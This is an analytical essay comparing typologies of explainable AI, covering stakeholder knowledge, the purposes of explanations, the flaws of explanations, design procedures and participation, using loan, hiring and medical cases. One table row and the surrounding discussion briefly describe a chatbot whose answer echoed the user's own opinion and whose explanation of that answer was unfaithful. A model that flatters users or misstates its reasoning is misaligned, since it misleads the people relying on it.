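*Beyond Expertise and Roles* describes people by what they know instead of by their role, using three kinds of knowledge in three contexts. It also lists seven objectives, any of which anyone can hold. One is contesting a decision, and a judge or an activist may want to contest a decision about somebody else. The table applies the framework to a loan.

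| | Formal knowledge | Instrumental knowledge | Personal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of the model | How to use modelling software | Tricks a developer has picked up |
| The data's subject | Theories of credit risk | How to read a credit file | Having missed a payment because an employer paid late |
| The wider setting | The history of discrimination in lending | Familiarity with automated services | Living in a neighbourhood that banks avoid |

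The column on personal knowledge is the most useful addition. Most schemes would class Yaojun, the vegan with a blood disorder, as a novice, but he knew enough about his illness to doubt the hospital model's rating. The applicant who owes €3,000 can spot a false debt in her file faster than a data scientist could.

However, knowing that a decision is wrong does not enable anyone to change it. CK could judge much better than a credit scorer whether she could afford €10 a month, but this did not get her the contract.

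### What the explanation is for

Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024), in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, object to the idea that good AI is always explainable AI. They argue that explainability is valuable only as a means to something else, so people should say what an explanation is supposed to achieve. They name three kinds of purpose. A later article, *Explanation needs and ethical demands* (Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), names four, which ScioWire's summary lists as follows.

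| End | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Developing AI | Finding faults in a model |
| Epistemic | Researching with AI | Generating knowledge |
| Economic | Deploying AI | Keeping users satisfied |
| Ethical, political or legal | Governing AI | Meeting codes, regulations and laws |

This typology makes it easier to notice when an explanation serves a different purpose from the one claimed for it. A court may explain its AI-assisted rulings out of respect for the people who lost, but the explanations also save it money by reducing appeals. A bank that advises a refused applicant may both help her and win back a customer. Serving both purposes is not wrong, but an organisation that measures only satisfaction will not notice if its explanations fail ethically.

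The fourth end is too broad for the cases in this area because it puts law and ethics under one heading, which hides how often they disagree. US guidance lets a lender compare a refused applicant with the average applicant. The lender's letter can then lawfully give her income as the reason for refusal, even when people with lower incomes got loans. European law grants a legal right to explanation, but Karlan and Kugelberg deny that there is a moral one.

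McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, offer a more detailed scheme with eight classes of stakeholder, adding accident investigators, courts and insurers to the usual ones. It also lists six purposes for explanations: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. They then match stakeholders in particular situations with the explanations they need. Four of their six situations show how this works.

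| Stakeholder and situation | Purpose | When it is needed | What it should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | The whole model |
| Investigator after an accident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | Afterwards | The whole model and single predictions |
| Expert user, such as a doctor | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the prediction | The whole model and single predictions |
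| Person whom a prediction concerns | Challenge | With the prediction | The single prediction |

A medical example from McDermid and colleagues illustrates what a regulator could gain from feature attribution. They trained two neural networks to predict when intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were about equally accurate, at 86.5 and 87.1 per cent, but feature attribution showed that the first gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age, while the second gave more weight to gender and age. The first also relied more on facts that doctors would consider, such as how deeply the patient was breathing. The researchers warn that the first network is not necessarily less biased, since a model can discriminate without using gender directly. But the comparison gives a regulator good reason to ask questions that the accuracy figures would not have prompted.

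The scheme works less well for people like Nora, the rejected job applicant. It offers her an explanation of her own prediction but not of the model as a whole, although she may want to know why the company measured what it did. McDermid and colleagues partly make up for this in their discussion, where they argue that XAI methods describe what a model does but cannot justify it, so the people who chose the data and trained the model must supply the reasons. The scheme also omits recourse. If an applicant accepts her refusal and wants to qualify next year, the only one of the six purposes that fits her is clarity, which everyone wants.

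### What can go wrong

Martens and colleagues trace the harms that explanations cause to seven flaws, which they illustrate mostly with credit scoring.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The letter cites stable employment, which the model does not use |
| Irrelevant | The letter lists every input, although most had no effect |
| Unstable | SHAP gives different reasons when the bank runs it again |
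| Incoherent | A customer without technical training receives SHAP values |
| Revealing | A counterfactual gives away the bank's income threshold |
| Unnecessary | The bank lists 100 inputs when earning $200 more would have been enough |
| Cherry-picked | The bank holds back the fact that a man would have got the loan |

A single flaw can lead to several harms, each of which can have several causes. In one of the scholars' examples, a model predicts that a defendant has a low risk of reoffending, and an explanation lists the most important features as the defendant's criminal record, unstable work and lack of support. The judge misreads the list as reasons to expect another crime and rejects a plea agreement, even though the list may have been faithful to the model.

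The typology does not specify for whom something is a flaw. Martens and colleagues classify the statement "If your income were higher than $3,000, you would have been approved" as revealing, because it discloses the bank's threshold. But the EU's Court of Justice suggested that a very similar kind of statement might satisfy a person's right to an explanation, so a disclosure that is a flaw for the bank may be one the applicant is entitled to.

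XAI researchers also distinguish pitfalls, which are harms that nobody intended, from dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately work against the people who use them. Of the seven flaws, only cherry-picking is deliberate in the example that Martens and colleagues give, but most of the others could be deliberate or unintended. Suppose two banks send a refused applicant the same letter, because both compare every refused applicant with all applicants. The first bank does so because its staff sincerely think this is the natural choice, while the second does so to hide how heavily it penalises debt.

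The difference matters for blame, and a court might punish the second bank more severely. It matters much less for the applicant, who receives the same misleading reason from both. Intentions are also hard to prove, but rules that fix the comparison group in advance would protect her from either bank without requiring regulators to prove what the staff intended.

### Which choices designers face

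Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, turn classification into a procedure in which designers ask who needs the explanation, what to explain and how to deliver it. "Who" covers developers, operators, validators (such as auditors) and subjects. "What" includes whether to explain one output or the whole model, whether to describe its behaviour or its internal mechanisms, and how much access and what resources the method requires. "How" covers numbers, images, text and interactive tools. At each step, designers should also consider three ethical risks: that some people get much better explanations than others, that explanations reinforce social inequality, and that nobody can be held accountable.

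They test this on an imagined hospital model that predicts which patients with heart failure will soon return. They choose SHAP and suggest a ranked bar chart because the explanation is for a hurried clinician who needs to know which factors raised a patient's risk. They then point out that these choices, though sensible, leave the patient without an explanation. The chart may also list earlier hospital stays as a cause of high risk without showing that such stays can depend on a patient's income. And a senior cardiologist gets the same chart as an exhausted junior doctor.

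One strength of the procedure is that it lets designers see these omissions in time to correct them, but it does not require any correction. A hospital with little money could note that the patient has been left out and proceed as planned.

The cases also make two of the recommendations look doubtful. Dhar and colleagues rate subjects' knowledge of the domain as low, which would have led a designer to underestimate Yaojun. They also recommend text for subjects because it is accessible, while acknowledging that textual explanations often oversimplify or invent things. Text therefore needs the most checking, but subjects have the fewest means of doing it. A designer could reduce this risk by writing the text from tested facts, such as a counterfactual the bank has run through its model, rather than letting a language model compose it freely.

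*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) sorts desiderata along three axes: what they apply to, what role they play and how people justify them. The first axis is the most helpful here. A desideratum can apply to the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people who use it or the institutions around it. Fairness, for example, applies mainly to the system, so a company cannot fix an unfair model by improving its explanations.

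The paper also criticises earlier lists for treating all desiderata as equals when some depend on others. It argues that trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness, so researchers should establish those first. This is a convincing account of when trust is justified, but it is wrong about when people actually trust a system. In the bar exam experiment, information raised people's trust without giving them a reason for it. Researchers who measure only trust could therefore conclude that a system has these basic properties when it does not.

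### The seven cases side by side

The table places the seven cases under three of these typologies. The placements are judgments, and several cases could go in more than one category.

| Case | Main end of the explanation | Flaw | What mainly has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, whom a hiring model rejects | Ethical or legal | Irrelevant, if it omits the design choices she questions | The AI system |
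| CK, whom a phone company refuses | Legal | Incoherent: a very good score and a refusal | Institutions |
| Teachers who lose their jobs because of a secret model | Ethical | None, because there was no explanation | Institutions |
| A refused borrower who gets advice | Economic and ethical | Cherry-picked, if the advice hides a reason such as age | The explanation |
| A refused borrower who could get conflicting reasons | Legal | Unstable or cherry-picked, depending on the cause | The explanation method or institutions |
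| A doctor who follows a biased model | Ethical and functional | No clear match | How people use the explanation |
| A chatbot user whose own opinion produced the answer | Economic | Unfaithful | The explanation method |

Langer and colleagues' five stakeholder classes would barely separate these cases, since five of the seven concern affected parties and the other two concern users. The four ends separate them slightly better, but they put CK in the same group as the borrower with conflicting reasons, although CK could not get an explanation and the borrower could get too many.

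The flaws that Martens and colleagues list distinguish more of the cases, but the list has two gaps. It covers only bad explanations, while the teachers suffered from having no explanation. In the doctor's case, the heatmap accurately showed what was wrong with the model. Martens and colleagues can identify the harm as a wrong decision, but none of the flaws clearly accounts for it. Calling the heatmap incoherent because clinicians failed to interpret it would mean that any explanation people misread is incoherent.

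Several pairs of cases look alike but need different remedies. The doctor and the chatbot user, for example, both trust an output they should question. A clearer presentation might help the doctor, because the explanation she received was accurate but hard to use. It would only make the chatbot user more likely to believe an explanation that was easy to read but inaccurate.

Conflicting reasons for the same refusal can also have different causes. More computation helps if the reasons vary between runs of SHAP, but not if the lists conflict because they use different comparison groups. The borrower sees two conflicting lists either way, and cannot tell which cause is responsible without knowing how the bank produced them.

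Nora and the borrower who gets advice both want a better outcome next time, and both could receive a counterfactual. Good advice may be all the borrower needs if the lending model is sound. But if the hiring model counts Nora's gender against her, advising her to gain experience will help the company avoid the real problem. Somebody has to examine each model and decide what it may take into account, because the quality of a counterfactual does not show whether the model is sound.

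None of the seven flaws properly covers an explanation that omits a value judgment. When the invented bank tells an applicant that she scored 3 and needed 5, the explanation is faithful, relevant, stable and easy to understand, but it leaves out the value judgment behind the threshold. Under Kasirzadeh's Reasons, Values, Stakeholders framework, an explanation should include such judgments, so the framework is worth using alongside a list of flaws. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap* can also cover them under its axis of justification, but someone using only its first axis might conclude that nothing has to change.

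### How deeply XAI research engages with ethics

Most researchers who mention ethics do not make such fine distinctions. For *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research*, Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024) searched the Scopus database for papers on both XAI and ethics and found 410. They kept 237 after screening the titles and abstracts, then read these in full and removed another 160, mostly because those papers treated XAI and ethics separately. They graded the remaining 77 from A (shallowest) to E (deepest).

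| Grade | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mentions ethics in passing | 29 |
| B | Discusses ethical principles without analysing them in depth | 21 |
| C | Analyses ethical questions but does not link them to the design of a particular tool | 12 |
| D | Proposes a tool informed by ethics but does not fully support the connection | 9 |
| E | Combines thorough ethical analysis with the design of a tool | 6 |

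About 65 per cent of the papers received an A or a B. Most of these mentioned ethics only in the abstract or introduction, often to explain why the work mattered. Six papers received an E, and two of them bear on the cases above. Amann and colleagues use the four principles of medical ethics to analyse clinical systems, and Sullivan and Verreault-Julien use the capability approach to judge advice to refused applicants.

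The grades measure both depth and usefulness for design. In the review's example, a systematic analysis of XAI in terms of Kantian ethics would get only a C if it did not help to design a tool. A much shallower paper that proposed a fairness method and cited a principle of non-discrimination would get a D. The six Es therefore show that few papers combine philosophy with engineering, but more than six may contain serious ethics. The 29 As are better evidence of shallowness, because those papers have neither depth nor usefulness for design.

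The counts also depend on how the reviewers graded and selected papers. When a paper fell between two grades, they could choose the lower one. Three doctoral students did the grading, and they acknowledge that it was partly subjective. The review included only peer-reviewed papers in English from 2016 onwards that used the vocabulary of ethics, so it may have missed work on "responsible AI" or "human-centred AI" that deals with the same problems. It counts nine papers with a D but names ten. It appeared in mid-2024, so it does not cover the recent studies of how chatbots explain their own answers.

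None of this makes the main finding unlikely, since a few misplaced papers would not change the fact that a large share of the sample mentions ethics without analysing it. The review is less informative about why. Nannini and colleagues recommend more training in ethics and more work across disciplines, which would help if researchers lack knowledge. They also mention that AI journals may not give authors room for philosophy, which training would not change.

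### The objection that power matters more

Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) argue instead, in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, that ethics has little effect on XAI because the technical community and its funders have too much power compared with the public. If they are right, better typologies will achieve little, because the people who could act on them have no reason to.

Their evidence comes from four tendencies in XAI research, which two of them encountered in their own work on medical images:

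- Explanations mostly serve engineers. In an earlier study that they cite, most organisations that used explanations did so to find faults in their own models, and not to inform the people affected. In another, with 12 practitioners on projects for social good, many said that they used XAI mainly to help get their papers published.
- Researchers design for easy problems. Highlighting part of a photograph of a bee works well enough, because anyone can recognise a leg. A neurosurgeon who saw the same kind of heatmap on a brain scan compared it to a picture of a dashboard with a little red on the accelerator and on several buttons, when all he wanted to know was what makes the car go.
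- Researchers often test for the wrong thing. In a review of XAI evaluations, 62 of 181 papers judged explanations by how plausible they were, more than used any other criterion. Jin noticed the danger when a doctor was satisfied with an explanation and trusted a prediction that was wrong.
- Researchers treat explanation and performance as rivals, which makes explanations look like a cost.

In each case the technical side benefits and users lose out. Jin and colleagues describe "paths of least resistance" rather than blaming individuals for this. A young researcher who follows the usual methods gets publications and funding more easily than one who questions them. Jin and colleagues admit that they used plausibility when they were new to the field, because everyone else did.

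The last tendency draws on the study from the doctor's case, in which AI predictions made 35 neurosurgeons more accurate but heatmaps added no significant improvement. Jin and colleagues found that the doctors moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. After seeing an explanation, they were as likely to change a decision for the worse as for the better. In related work, Jin and colleagues proved that a doctor and a model can together outperform either alone if the explanations reliably indicate when the model may be wrong. This gives researchers a better goal than making explanations plausible. Still, the predictions alone made the doctors more accurate, and a patient may care about that more than about whether her doctor relied on the AI too much.

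Several of the cases support the objection. CK's problem was identifiable without a better typology. Even after she won in court, the company would not disclose more and the city would not force it to. The bank that chooses the comparison group and the AI company that shows only a summary of its model's reasoning also control explanations in ways that the people who receive them cannot.

Other cases fit the objection less well. In the hospital, the doctor, the patient and the manufacturer would all have been better off if the clinicians had noticed that the models were biased, but the heatmaps did not help them do so. The health-cost algorithm also fits the objection poorly, since the manufacturer worked with the researchers on a fix once they had demonstrated the error. A clear distinction between cost and need would have helped from the start. Jin and colleagues could reply that the error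 lasted so long because the patients it harmed had no say in the design. That is plausible, but then power and the conceptual mistake are both part of the explanation.

The objection is also hard to test, because it can accommodate every rival explanation. For example, researchers may prefer photographs of insects to brain scans because the photographs are free and neurosurgeons have to be paid for their time. Jin and colleagues could answer that funding determines what is cheap, and that funding is a form of power. One could test a narrower version of the objection, for instance by comparing XAI research in fields where affected people have strong legal rights with research in fields where they do not.

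Even if power is the main cause, people who want to challenge it need to know what to demand. Jin and colleagues recommend asking of every design choice whom it serves and whom it puts at risk, which is similar to what Dhar and colleagues ask under "who". The teachers' lawyers would have to demand an explanation, the borrower's lawyers a different comparison, and the chatbot user's lawyers a test of what influenced the answer. Someone who confused these could win the power to make demands and still demand the wrong thing.

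### What participation can change

The most direct answer to the objection is to involve affected people in the design. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* argues for designing with stakeholders as well as for them, since they have personal knowledge that designers lack and may disagree with designers about what counts as an error. It also draws on participatory action research, in which the people who live with a problem help to investigate it. These people are often better able to notice mistakes than developers, who rarely suffer the consequences. Jin's experience supports this, because only interviews with neurosurgeons revealed that a standard way of evaluating explanations could mislead them.

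An organization can consult people without sharing decisions with them. Hospitals also have good reasons to listen to neurosurgeons, who have much more power than most people refused a loan. Nannini and colleagues warn that differences in expertise and priorities make cooperation difficult, and that corporate interests can make it harder still.

Suppose the invented bank asks a panel of former applicants to compare its two lending rules. Rule B leads to 30 more defaults than rule A but 60 fewer wrongful refusals. The bank prefers rule A because it considers a default five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. After hearing how refusals affected people's lives, the panel decides that a default is only one and a half times as bad, which favours rule B. If the bank thanks the panel and keeps rule A, the panel has improved only the bank's reputation. It might even have made matters worse, since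 the bank can now claim that it consulted the people affected.

For the panel to have real influence, the bank would have to accept its decision within agreed limits, or at least publish the panel's ratio next to its own and explain the difference to a regulator. Someone other than the bank should choose and pay the members. The panel should not consist only of people the bank refused, because other customers may pay higher interest if more borrowers default. To weigh wrongful refusals against defaults, the members would also need the bank's figures on how many of each a rule would cause.

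A panel suits general questions such as the lending rule, the comparison group or the inputs that the model may use. Using a panel to review one person's refusal would be slow and intrusive, so an independent caseworker or a court is more appropriate. A panel also cannot replace technical work, because former applicants can decide that explanations should be faithful but need researchers to test whether the explanations meet that standard.
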